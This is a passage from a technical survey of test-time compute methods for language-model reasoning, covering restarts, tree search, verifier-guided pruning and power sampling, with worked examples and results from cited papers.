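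Another assumption is that the language model has learned the true probabilities. Kim and colleagues prove that this happens for a model with a separate parameter for every pair of states. A language model has to generalise across situations and may confuse them. Pipis and colleagues consider n situations, each with a different correct step. In the training data, the correct step follows with probability 1 − p, and an easy step that is the same in every situation follows with probability p. A learner that cannot tell the situations apart gives each correct step a probability of only (1 − p)/n. With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the correct step has a probability of 70% in the data, but the learner gives it 14% and gives the easy step 30%. Greedy decoding then always takes the easy step, and if that step leads back to an earlier point, the model loops.

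Pipis and colleagues produced such loops in small transformers trained on random walks through star-shaped graphs. They also measured looping in open reasoning models on problems from the AIME, a mathematics contest for secondary-school students. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, against 4% for QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it was trained on. Higher temperatures removed most of the loops, but the smaller model's chains remained longer than the larger one's. In the random-walk model, a step that is hard to learn ends up with too small an ε, which increases the hitting time.

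The first task also specifies the walk's target in advance. Kim and colleagues compare this to proving a stated theorem, and acknowledge that in many problems the answer has to be worked out. The hitting time counts steps only until the walk first reaches the right state, but a model that cannot recognise the right answer may write it down and continue reasoning.

Finally, in the theory, the walk can eventually get from any state to any other for any ε above zero, so it always escapes a trap if it runs long enough. A chain of thought that commits to a false assumption and never questions it does not escape, however long it runs.

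### Barriers and traps

A simplified example, which is not from Kim and colleagues, shows how much dead ends matter. A barrier is a hard step that the walk needs to take, and a trap is a region with no way out. The budget allows either one long walk or five walks that are each a fifth as long and start from the beginning. A strategy succeeds if any of its walks reaches the goal.

Suppose that hard steps arrive at a constant rate, that each one takes the walk past the next barrier, and that the long walk is long enough to expect five of them. Each short walk then expects one. When a walk expects λ hard steps, its chance of getting at least m is

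1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(m−1)/(m−1)!).

If the problem needs five hard steps, one long walk (λ = 5) succeeds 56% of the time. A short walk (λ = 1) succeeds only 0.4% of the time, and at least one of five short walks succeeds about 2% of the time. If the problem needs just one hard step, one long walk and five short ones have the same 99.3% chance of success. Restarting loses nothing in this case because the rate is constant, so the time a walk has already waited doesn't affect its chances.

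Now suppose 60% of first moves lead into a trap. One walk can succeed at most 40% of the time, however long it is. The probability that five walks all fall into the trap is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so restarts can succeed up to 92% of the time if each short walk is long enough to finish. The table combines the two effects.

| Hard steps needed | One long walk, no traps | Five short walks, no traps | One long walk, 60% trapped | Five short walks, 60% trapped |
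|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 40% | 77% |
| 2 | 96% | 78% | 38% | 43% |
| 3 | 88% | 34% | 35% | 15% |
| 5 | 56% | 2% | 22% | 1% |

Continuing a long walk works better when there are several barriers in a row, because a restart loses the progress past earlier barriers. But if the walk is trapped, restarting is better because there is no progress worth keeping. When a problem has both barriers and traps, the better strategy depends on the parameter values. With the values used here, restarting works better for one or two barriers and worse for three or more.

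The figures for restarts assume a verifier that recognises success. If all the trapped walks gave the same wrong answer, a majority vote over the five walks would be right at most 32% of the time, compared with 40% for a single walk.

According to *First passage under restart with branching* (2018), restarting a random process at random times raises its average completion time if the standard deviation of that time is smaller than its mean. *First passage under stochastic resetting in an interval* (2018) adds that restarts can lower the average if the standard deviation is larger than the mean. For a walk that must cross m barriers in a row, the standard deviation of the completion time is 1/√m times the mean. Restarts therefore make no difference with one barrier, where the two are equal, but raise the average with five, where the ratio is 0.45. If some walks never finish, the average completion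 time is infinite, and restarts can make it finite.

The rule covers only occasional restarts. *First Passage Time in Geometric Resetting of First-Order Methods in Linear Programming* (2026) describes an exception, a process that takes either one step or a large number of steps, with equal probability. If the large number is 100, the mean is 50.5 and the standard deviation is 49.5, so by the rule, occasional restarts will slow the process down. But if it restarts after every unsuccessful step, it finishes in two steps on average.

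### Evidence from real chains

Real chains of thought contain something like traps. In *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 484 wrong solutions to hard mathematics problems by four open models with 4 to 120 billion parameters. In 89% of them, a language model acting as judge found an early wrong commitment that the rest of the chain never corrected. In a larger set of chains, 44% of such commitments came in the first fifth of the text. The 89% figure is partly a result of examining only wrong solutions, because a chain that recovered from its mistake would usually have reached the right answer and been excluded.

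A better test is to restart a model from different points in the same chain. When Chen and colleagues cut a 20-billion-parameter model's chains just before the wrong commitment, 17.5% of the new continuations reached the right answer. When they cut later, where the model was already trying to check or repair its work, only 6.7% did. So a model can escape these traps but usually doesn't, and removing the mistake works better than continuing after it. A restart method based on this finding raised the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model from 64.5% to 69.1% on five benchmarks, but lowered that of the largest model from 80.6% to 79.2%. Chen and colleagues suggest that for a strong model, the gain from escaping traps may not make up for the loss from discarding reasoning that was nearly right.

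There is also evidence that restarts throw away useful progress. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) compared continuing a partial chain with starting afresh for the same total number of tokens. It used 13 mathematics problems that a small model, Ministral-3 3B, usually solved when it continued from a late point in its own chain. Continuing won in all nine cases where the budgets matched exactly. But on 11 of the 13 problems, fresh attempts with a large enough budget also succeeded at least three quarters of the time. The partial chain therefore mostly saved tokens and did not make an unreachable solution reachable, as one would expect if it had already passed some barriers that a new attempt could also pass. Bulut chose these problems because their partial chains were good, so the result does not apply to chains that have gone wrong.

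Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, model mathematical proof in a way similar to the example above. A solver must first discover a workable strategy, with the same chance in every block of tokens, and then carry it out. They prove that if any discovered strategy can be completed within the same block, one long run and several short ones are equally good. If carrying out the strategy may take longer and discoveries are very rare, one long run is best. If some strategies fail however long the solver works on them, which is a kind of trap, short runs are best.

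To find out which case applies, they gave four models a correct strategy of at most 25 words for each of 57 olympiad-level problems and measured how many tokens the models needed to complete each proof. GPT-5.5 completed 162 of 171 runs within 200,000 tokens and six more by 1.6 million. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 113 runs by the first limit and 153 by the second. So GPT-5.5's main obstacle without help is finding a strategy, while Opus 4.8 often needs more time to carry one out.

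Hasan and colleagues also compared always continuing an unfinished run with always restarting it. They counted how many solved runs each policy lost relative to the better choice on each problem. With Muse Spark 1.2, always continuing lost an average of 9.7 solved runs at each decision point, and always restarting lost 0.6. With Opus 4.8, always continuing lost 2.2 and always restarting lost 3.1, but a gap that small could be chance with only three runs per problem.

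## How do tree search methods explore intermediate steps?

A tree search can backtrack to a good partial solution and take a different next step, instead of continuing the same chain of thought or starting again. A program outside the language model stores partial chains, has the model extend them, and selects which ones to pursue. This works well only if the program can distinguish promising partial chains from hopeless ones, often long before they are close to an answer.

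### The Game of 24

In the Game of 24, a player must combine four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number once, to make 24. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, used it to test a tree search with GPT-4. A solution takes three equations, each of which replaces two numbers with one. The search treats each equation as a step and proceeds in rounds:

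1. **Propose.** The program shows the model the remaining numbers and asks for possible next equations. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, the equation 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 6, 9 and 13, while 4 + 9 = 13 leaves 10, 13 and 13.
2. **Score.** The model tries a few combinations of the remaining numbers and rates its chances of reaching 24 as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program asks for three ratings of each candidate.
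3. **Choose.** The program keeps the five best candidates and drops the rest.
4. **Stop.** After three rounds, the program returns the best solution it has.

The first equation can make the game unwinnable. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, a player who starts with 10 − 4 = 6 can continue with 13 − 9 = 4 and 4 × 6 = 24. A chain of thought that starts with 4 + 9 = 13 has already failed, even though the equation is true, because no combination of the remaining 10, 13 and 13 makes 24. About 60% of GPT-4's ordinary chains of thought had failed by the end of their first equation.

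Yao and colleagues used 100 relatively hard games:

| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| One chain of thought (average) | 4% |
| Majority vote over 100 chains | 9% |
| Tree search, keeping one candidate per round | 45% |
| Best of 100 chains, chosen by checking the answers | 49% |
| Tree search, keeping five candidates per round | 74% |

Sampling 100 chains and checking their answers accounts for 45 of the 70 percentage points between the 4% and 74% in the paper's abstract. This check is realistic here because anyone can verify that an equation makes 24. The remaining 25 points are still a substantial gain. In at least 25 of the games, the tree search found a solution that none of the 100 chains contained.

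More samples would probably have closed this gap only slowly. If every game had the same 4% chance per chain, at least one of 100 chains would have succeeded in 98% of the games. The actual figure was 49%, so GPT-4 must have had almost no chance on many of them. The search did well even when it kept only one candidate per round, so much of its advantage came from comparing several next steps before committing to one.

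However, the comparison did not use matched compute. Yao and colleagues counted a complete chain and a single state in the tree as one unit each, although each state also needed three ratings. The game is also a tiny search problem. It has at most 36 possible first equations, 18 second ones and 6 third ones, so a conventional program could try all 3,888 sequences.

### Beam search and depth-first search

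The procedure above is usually called beam search. It is a breadth-first search that limits how many partial chains it keeps, and that limit is the beam width. Traditionally, each partial chain is scored by the probability of its text so far. A beam of width one is the same as greedy decoding. In the earlier two-step example, where the first step was A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, it keeps only A and misses the most probable text, B b₁. A beam of width two keeps both first steps and finds it.

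Yao and colleagues used depth-first search for small crosswords, where each step fills in a word. The program tries the most promising word first and continues until the grid is full or the model rates the puzzle as impossible, for example because a remaining word would have to start with "tzxc". It then returns to the previous state and tries the next candidate. A model can also backtrack within a single chain of thought, but the failed attempt then stays in its context, whereas a tree search removes it.

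Depth-first search can return to alternatives that beam search would have dropped. However, it may spend a long time exploring below a bad early step if the scores there stay high enough. Best-first search avoids this by always extending the highest-scoring partial chain anywhere in the tree, but it depends heavily on early scores, which may be the least reliable.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search revises its scores over repeated rounds. Each round starts at the prompt and moves down the tree until it reaches an untried step. The program adds that step to the tree and estimates its value, either by having the model complete the solution from there or by using a scorer. It then updates the average result of every step on the path, so in later rounds it more often picks steps that have led to good results.

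The program also has to give poorly explored steps another chance. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, give the standard rule, known as UCT. At state z, the program tries every available step once and then picks the step a with the highest value of

Q(z, a) + c × √(ln n(z) / n(z, a)).

Here Q(z, a) is the average result so far of taking step a from state z, n(z) is the number of visits to z, and n(z, a) is the number of times the program has taken a from z. The second term is a bonus for steps with few visits, and the exploration constant c sets its size.

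Suppose the program has visited a state 20 times. It took step A 16 times, with an average result of 0.5, and step B 4 times, with an average of 0.25. If c is 0.5, the totals are 0.72 for A and 0.68 for B, so the program takes A again. If c is 1, the totals are 0.93 for A and 1.12 for B, so it takes B.

The right value of the constant c depends on the task, and a poor choice can ruin the search. In *LLM-First Search*, Herr, Rocktäschel and Raileanu (2025) ran Monte Carlo tree search with three values of c, using a common variant of the formula that gives a larger bonus to steps the model considers likely. They tested it on small Sudoku grids and on Countdown, which resembles the Game of 24 but has other targets and up to seven numbers. The table shows the share of games GPT-4o won, with the researchers' own method in the last column.

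| Task | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 2.5 | LLM-First Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, five numbers | 60% | 62% | 60% | 63% |
| Countdown, seven numbers | 33% | 33% | 24% | 47% |
| Sudoku, 4 × 4 | 100% | 2% | 0% | 97% |
| Sudoku, 6 × 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

Doubling the constant from 0.5 to 1 reduced the success rate on the smaller Sudoku from 100% to 2% but made almost no difference on Countdown. A plausible reason is that solving a Sudoku takes many placements in a row, so a search that keeps returning to alternatives near the top of the tree uses up its budget before it fills a grid.

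LLM-First Search has no exploration constant because the model itself decides when to switch paths. At each state, the program prompts the model to decide whether to continue on the current path. If it continues, the model rates the possible next steps, and the program takes the highest-rated one and adds the others to a queue. Otherwise, the program jumps to the highest-rated step in the queue. With o3-mini, a reasoning model, this method solved 79% of the seven-number Countdown games and 25% of the 6 × 6 Sudokus, while Monte Carlo tree search solved 41% and 4%.

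Those baselines used only c = 0.5, the value that had worked best overall with GPT-4o. Herr and colleagues compared their method only with other tree searches, so we cannot tell whether independent samples would have done as well. Judging by the percentages, they also tested only 9 to 19 games per task, each played five times.

### When pruning removes the right answer

The ideal score for a partial chain is the chance that the model reaches a correct answer from there. A program has to estimate this chance, commonly with a step-level verifier, a model trained to judge unfinished solutions. In beam search, bad estimates can make the program drop every partial chain that leads to a correct answer, and Hariri and colleagues point out that no later computation can then recover any of them.

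Even a small chance of losing the correct path at each cut adds up quickly. If there is only one correct path and it survives each of ten cuts with probability 0.9, it survives all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. For a 90% chance of surviving all ten, it would need to survive each one about 99% of the time. Having several correct paths helps, since the search fails only if it loses all of them. With three such paths that survive independently, at least one would remain about 72% of the time. But similar paths often don't survive independently, because a scorer that underrates one correct approach will often underrate others like it.

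Pruning a partial chain is entirely safe only if the check used is sound, meaning it rejects a chain only when no continuation could be correct. In the Game of 24, a program that tries every way of combining 10, 13 and 13 performs a sound check. A model's impression that the numbers are too big may be right, but it doesn't guarantee that no solution exists, and learned verifiers generally don't provide that guarantee either.

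Another remedy is to make fewer cuts. With five cuts instead of ten, the path in the example would survive 59% of the time, though each wrong path would run longer before the program dropped it. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) makes the interval between checks adjustable. Frequent checks give beam search, and a single check at the end gives best-of-n. Adjusting the interval to the problem gave up to 3.1% higher accuracy than beam search and up to 3.6% higher than best-of-n, with over 52% less compute.

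### How many samples does a correct path need?

In *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) study how beam search can lose a correct answer even when it scores partial texts by the model's own probability. Their program has no direct access to the probabilities, so it estimates them by sampling N next tokens for each partial text and counting how often each appears. They construct a case in which the correct token has probability 1/C at every step, with C at least 50. If N is at most C²/16, beam search loses the correct answer at least half the time. For example, when the correct token has probability 1/80, this happens even with 400 samples for each partial text.

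Rare tokens cause the problem because there are so many that some turn up by chance, look more likely than they are, and push the correct text out of the beam. He and colleagues therefore have the program ignore any token whose observed frequency is below a threshold. Under their assumptions, the number of samples the program needs then grows roughly in proportion to C instead of C².

Search could take much less compute than best-of-n on long problems. If the correct token has probability one half at each of 20 steps, only about one in a million complete samples gets every token right. A beam search needs only enough samples at each step to identify the correct token, so under the same assumptions its compute does not have to grow exponentially with length.

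The main assumption, which is strong, is that at every length the correct partial text is more probable than any other partial text of the same length, by a fixed margin that accumulates with each token. The correct token is then always the most probable next token, so greedy decoding with exact probabilities would find the answer without any search. The guarantee therefore excludes problems where the model assigns a higher probability to a wrong first step, which are the problems that motivate tree search. He and colleagues prove that some condition of this kind is necessary by showing that, without one, a beam of width one can lose the correct answer at least three quarters of the time, however many samples it draws.

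### When search exploits the scorer

A scorer can also mislead the search by rating wrong steps too highly. Suppose it gives a top score to 1% of wrong steps. Among four wrong candidates, there is a 4% chance that at least one gets a top score. Among 256, the chance is 92%. A larger search is therefore more likely to encounter wrong steps with top scores. Beam search risks selecting them at every step, while best-of-n selects by score only once.

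Snell and colleagues observed this in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), using a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 competition mathematics problems. They trained a step-level verifier by having the model complete solutions from many intermediate steps and estimating how often each step led to a correct answer. An earlier verifier, trained on human ratings of GPT-4's solutions, had been easy to exploit, even with best-of-n sampling.

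For example, with a budget of 16, their beam search could sample 16 first steps, keep the best four, and sample four continuations of each. Beam search was clearly better than best-of-n at small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew towards 256, and it often did worse than best-of-n. Some of the solutions it chose ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, while others were only one or two steps long.

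Snell and colleagues also tried lookahead search, which scores a step only after the model has written up to three more steps from it. Lookahead search generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget, even though looking ahead should make the scores more accurate. This was partly because the extra steps used some of the budget. Snell and colleagues suggest that lookahead search also exploited the verifier the most because it was the most powerful of the three methods.

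The results depended on how often the model solved a problem without search. On the easiest two fifths of the problems, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew. On the next two fifths, it consistently beat best-of-n, presumably because the model rarely found a correct answer without guidance. No method made much progress on the hardest fifth.

Choosing the best method for each level of difficulty nearly matched or beat best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the compute, for example 16 samples instead of 64. But this figure leaves out the 2,048 samples per problem used to estimate difficulty. The budgets also count only the model's sampled answers, not the verifier's work, which favours beam search because beam search needs a score for every step.

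### Training a model to write the tree

The methods described so far use a model that learned to write text as a single sequence. In *TSLM*, Kim, Doo and Seo (2026) instead trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on complete search trees, including the failed branches. At each state, the model writes several possible next steps and marks each as worth extending, a dead end or the goal. A program then puts each promising branch into a separate context, and the model extends it. Each context contains the steps that led to that branch and the alternatives the model had already listed at the same point, but nothing from unrelated branches.

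On the Game of 24, this model solved every test game. The same base model, trained only on correct solutions, solved 17%. With an external Tree of Thoughts search, that second model solved 32%, counting a game as solved if any of the first 100 answers was correct. (One passage in the paper gives 17% for the external search as well.) A model trained on the entire search written out as one long text solved 47%. It had also learned from failed branches, so the difference between 47% and 100% is better evidence that separating the branches helps than the other two comparisons are.

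The gain was smaller on other tasks. In finding routes through grids larger than those in training, the tree-writing model succeeded 91.5% of the time, compared with 81.1% for the model trained on searches in one long text and 42.7% for the external search. The tree-writing model solved 61.6% of the GSM8K word problems, compared with 55.8% after training on correct solutions only and 60.8% after reinforcement learning.

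The paper counts the model's result as a single attempt even when it is a whole tree search, so the comparison with a model that writes one solution does not use matched compute. The small gain on GSM8K may be partly due to the training data. A program can generate complete and correct search trees for the Game of 24, but for word problems the researchers had to assemble approximate trees from a model's own attempts and known solutions.

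### Enumerating different continuations

Independent samples often repeat one another, especially when the model is confident. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (Li, Zenn and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by listing distinct texts in a fixed order. The program first writes the greedy text and records every position where another token was also reasonably likely. It then picks the untried alternative whose text so far has the highest probability and completes it greedily. It uses no random draws and needs no scorer.

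In the two-step example, the first text is A followed by one of its endings. The most probable untried alternative is B, with probability 0.4, so the second text is B b₁. Two independent samples have only a 59% chance of including B b₁.

Many branches differ only in wording, so the program abandons a branch once it matches ten consecutive tokens of an earlier continuation. Over 85% of the abandoned branches would have reached the same answer as the earlier continuation. The program can also reuse the computation for shared beginnings, so it generates fewer new tokens than independent sampling does for the same number of texts.

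Li and colleagues tested the method on a small model with half a billion parameters. A majority vote over eight texts per problem answered 44.4% of GSM8K problems correctly, compared with 38.7% for random sampling under the same rule for excluding unlikely tokens. The best plain sampling baseline, at a temperature of 0.6, reached 41.3%, and ordinary beam search reached 36.9%. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the best version of the method produced at least one correct program in eight for 53% of problems, compared with 48% for sampling at a temperature of 0.6.

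These gains are modest, but they are measured against the right baseline, which is the same model generating the same number of texts. The method uses no scorer, so it cannot exploit a scorer's errors. But it never tries a token that the exclusion rule removes, however large the budget. It also tries probable texts first, which helps only to the extent that more probable texts are more likely to be correct.

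### Why published results are hard to compare

Papers on most other tree search methods use less careful baselines. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field and concluded that a fair comparison of published results at equal compute is currently infeasible. Many papers do not report how many tokens their scorers processed. They also use different hardware, and their models range from about 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. A fair ranking would require rerunning all the methods under the same conditions.

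The survey proposes that researchers report the cost of each part. A model with P parameters needs roughly 2P arithmetic operations for each token, so the total is approximately

2 × P(model) × T(model) + 2 × P(scorer) × T(scorer) + other checks,

where T is the number of tokens each one processes, and other checks include running code. Suppose a model with 7 billion parameters writes 10,000 tokens, and a scorer of the same size processes 30,000 tokens to rate the partial chains. The scorer then accounts for three quarters of the compute. A paper that reported only the written tokens would make the search look four times cheaper than it was.

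Counting the answers a search returns does not solve the problem either, because pass@k assumes independent attempts and these answers often share their first steps.

According to the survey, Monte Carlo tree search typically improves on greedy decoding by 10 to 40% in mathematics and programming, where a program can often check the final answer. But greedy decoding makes only one attempt, so repeated sampling with a check on the answer might have achieved much of the same gain. The survey reports little benefit from tree search on open-ended tasks without such a check. When the scorer is weak or takes a lot of compute, it recommends a small majority vote or a simple ranking of complete answers.

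## Can resampling parts of a chain find better answers without training?

Tree search needs something to score partial solutions, and a poor scorer can mislead it. A newer group of methods instead uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to text. In the original version, a program has the model write a draft, picks a point, and has the model rewrite everything after it. The program then keeps either the old draft or the new one, depending mainly on which is more probable. The chosen point can be near the beginning, so the program can undo an early step. These methods improve accuracy on mathematics and programming problems without further training. Researchers disagree about whether the improvement comes from escaping bad lines of reasoning or simply from selecting probable texts.

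### The power distribution

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed drawing texts from the power distribution. It takes the model's probability for each whole text, raises it to a power α above 1, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(y) = p(y)^α / Σ p(y′)^α,

where the sum runs over all possible texts y′. If α is 4, a text that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

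Sampling at a temperature of 1/α also raises probabilities to the power α, but it does so one token at a time and rescales after each token. The choice of a token therefore does not depend on how probable its continuations are. Karan and Du prove that the two distributions differ.

The difference matters in the earlier two-step example, where A was the likelier first step but B b₁ was the most probable whole text.

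| Method | Starts with A | Starts with B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60% | 40% |
| Temperature 1/4, one step at a time | 84% | 16% |
| Power 4, applied to whole texts | 11% | 89% |

At power 4, the four texts that start with A have a combined weight of 4 × 0.15⁴, or about 0.0020, while B b₁ alone has 0.36⁴, or about 0.0168. At a temperature of 1/4, the first choice depends only on 0.6⁴ and 0.4⁴, which favours A.

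More generally, the power distribution favours a step with a few very probable continuations over a step with many improbable ones. Karan and Du expect this to help with reasoning, where a wrong early step can look promising but lead only to improbable continuations.

### Cutting, rewriting and accepting

A program cannot sample from the power distribution directly, because the sum covers every possible text. But it can easily compute how much more probable one text is than another, since the sum cancels out. The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, needs only such ratios. It makes a series of random changes to a candidate, with a rule for accepting them that eventually turns the candidate into a draw from the desired distribution. Karan and Du apply it to text as follows:

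1. **Cut.** The program picks a position in the current text x, with every position equally likely.
2. **Rewrite.** It keeps everything before that position and has the model write the rest again, at a temperature of 1/α. This gives a new text, x′.
3. **Accept or reject.** It replaces x with x′ with probability

min{1, [p(x′)/p(x)]^α × q(x | x′)/q(x′ | x)},

and otherwise keeps x. Here q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current text is x, and q(x | x′) is the probability of the reverse proposal. The second factor corrects for the fact that the model proposes some texts more often than others.

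If the model rewrote text at a temperature of 1, the expression would simplify to [p(x′)/p(x)]^(α−1). At α = 4, the program would accept every rewrite more probable than the current text, and it would accept one half as probable one time in eight. These occasional steps to less probable text distinguish the method from hill climbing. They become rarer as α grows, and Karan and Du note that with an infinite α the program accepts only increases in probability.

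When the current text in the two-step example is A a₁, the program cuts at the first step half the time, and the model then writes B 16% of the time, so about one attempt in 12 proposes a text starting with B. The formula gives 42 for B b₁ before the cap of 1, so the program always accepts it. It accepts the reverse move only one time in 42. If the first draft comes from low-temperature sampling, the chance that the current text starts with B rises from 16% to 62% after ten attempts and approaches 89% after many more.

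A real chain of thought has hundreds of tokens, and only a few of them may matter much. If the decisive step comes at token 20 of 600, there is only a 29% chance that at least one of ten random cuts reaches back that far. Karan and Du acknowledge that the number of attempts such algorithms need can grow exponentially with the length of the text.

The method builds the text in blocks of 192 tokens to avoid starting from a poor full-length draft. After adding each block, it makes ten attempts to revise everything written so far, and it continues up to 3,072 tokens. On MATH500, where the average answer had 679 tokens, the method generates an estimated 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. This multiple grows in proportion to the length of the text, so with the same settings an answer ten times as long would take about 88 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

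### Results against reinforcement learning

Karan and Du compared their sampler with versions of the same models trained on MATH problems using GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They also tested the models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The table gives the percentage of single answers that were correct.

| Model | Benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
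|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
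| | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Power sampling came within four points of reinforcement learning on MATH500 for both Qwen models, and it scored higher on HumanEval for all three models. The HumanEval result is less impressive because the reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems. That training also seems to have made Phi-3.5-mini worse at programming, since its HumanEval score fell from 21.3% to 13.4%.

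Low-temperature sampling is a more useful baseline because it needs no extra computation. On MATH500, it accounts for more than 60% of power sampling's improvement over ordinary sampling for each model, and power sampling adds the remaining 3.0 to 7.8 points. A few attempts at revision produce most of that remaining gain. Two attempts per block scored 3 to 4 points higher than none, and increasing from two to ten added at most another 3 to 4 points.

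### Faster samplers

Each revision must wait for the previous one, so the method is slow even on hardware that can process many texts at once. In *Power-SMC*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) found that it took 10 to 43 times as long as ordinary sampling. Their alternative uses sequential Monte Carlo to grow 64 partial texts in parallel, each with a weight. When a text gains a token v, the program multiplies the text's weight by p(v)^α / q(v), where q(v) is the probability with which it drew v. Every 64 tokens, the program checks whether a few texts have most of the weight. If they do, it copies texts with high weights, drops texts with low ones, and makes the weights equal again. At the end, it picks one text at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

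Azizi and colleagues prove that, for a program that cannot look ahead, a temperature of 1/α keeps the weights as stable as possible. The multiplier is then the sum of p(v)^α over all next tokens v, whichever token the program draws. Texts therefore lose weight where the model is uncertain about the next token.

In the two-step example, an average of 10.6 of the 64 texts start with B. At the second step, the program multiplies their weights by 0.656, because the model gives b₁ a high probability. It multiplies the weights of the other texts by 0.016, because the model gives the four endings after A equal probabilities. The texts that start with B then have 89% of the total weight, as the power distribution requires. But if B were so rare that none of the texts started with it, changing the weights could not produce any that did.

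In 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, Power-SMC was the most accurate of the training-free methods tested, and its elapsed time was 0.8 to 3.3 times that of ordinary sampling. It generates 64 texts, roughly seven times as many tokens as Karan and Du estimate for their sampler, but the hardware processes them in parallel.

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, look ahead instead. They show that the power distribution's next-token probabilities are the low-temperature probabilities multiplied by a correction for each token, then rescaled. The correction is the sum of p(rest)^α over all the ways to finish the text after that token. In the two-step example, it is 0.016 for A and 0.656 for B, which turns an 84% preference for A into an 89% preference for B. Computing the sum is infeasible for real text, so the program estimates it by having the model write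 eight continuations from each of eight candidates. This was up to about ten times faster than Metropolis-Hastings.

Ji and colleagues also report results for a majority vote over 16 texts, which scored 78.9% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, compared with 75.8% for their own sampler and 74.8% for Karan and Du's. Ji and colleagues' sampler did better than the vote in the other eight comparisons among models not trained with reinforcement learning, once by only 0.2 points, but it generated many more continuations than the vote's 16 texts.

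### Cutting at decision points

Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, keep the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm but change where it cuts the chain. The first few tokens of a proof may determine whether it uses induction or contradiction, but most random cuts come much later, where resampling changes only details. Their program therefore favours positions where entropy, a measure of how evenly the model's probability is spread over possible next tokens, has just risen, because several continuations have become plausible there. An extra factor in the acceptance rule corrects for the uneven choice of cuts, so the target distribution stays the same. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, also concentrate on high-entropy positions and report a speed-up of up to 12.6 times over Metropolis-Hastings.

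To check whether entropy-based cuts fall at real decision points, Zhou and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, label cuts without telling it which method had made them. On MATH500, it labeled 19.6% of the entropy-based cuts and 5.6% of the random ones as places where the solution could have taken a substantially different direction. Across five models, accuracy on MATH500 was 0.1 to 5.9 points higher with entropy-based cuts than with random ones.

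They also prove that, in a simplified tree of possible texts where each text contains k decisions, the entropy-based method comes close to the power distribution after a number of attempts proportional to k. Random cuts need a number at least proportional to T/b, where T is the length of the text and b is the position of the first decision. Ignoring constant factors, if a text of 1,000 tokens has five decisions and the first is at token 10, the entropy-based method needs roughly 5 attempts and random cuts need at least 100.

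However, the theorem assumes that all complete texts are about equally probable. It covers movement between equally good alternatives, such as two valid proof strategies, but not cases where the sampler must pass through less probable texts to leave a probable wrong one.

### Do the samplers reach their target?

With unlimited computation, all of these algorithms would sample from the power distribution. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that with realistic amounts of computation the algorithms do not come close to doing so, and mostly just keep the most probable candidates they generate.

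One experiment compared 400 steps of the Metropolis-Hastings sampler with a hill climber that leaves out the correction factor q. As the power α increased, the sampler accepted almost nothing except more probable texts and stopped moving for long stretches, because two versions of a long passage can differ enormously in probability. If the new version is less probable by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, a sampler that rewrites at a temperature of 1 accepts it once in 22,000 attempts at power 2, and once in about 10¹³ attempts at power 4. Neither is likely to happen in ten attempts, so the exact power hardly matters. A standard remedy is parallel tempering, which runs several chains at different powers and lets them exchange texts.

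The lookahead method has a related problem. Its correction is an average over sampled continuations, but one is usually so much more probable than the rest that it determines the average. The program then tends to choose the candidate with the most probable single continuation.

Power-SMC quickly concentrates on a few texts. Talwar and colleagues tracked the effective sample size, which is 64 when all 64 texts have equal weight and 1 when a single text has all the weight. At power 4, it fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens, and by the end the 64 texts had only six distinct beginnings.

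They then built a simpler method that makes no attempt to sample from the power distribution. It generates 16 texts at low temperature, and every 64 tokens it keeps the four most probable and copies them to restore the original number. This is close to beam search with 64-token steps. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Base:

| Method | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0% | 28.6% |
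| Low temperature | 63.1% | 31.4% |
| Best-of-n, by average log-probability per token | 67.2% | 32.2% |
| Selection with periodic copying | 70.0% | 29.7% |
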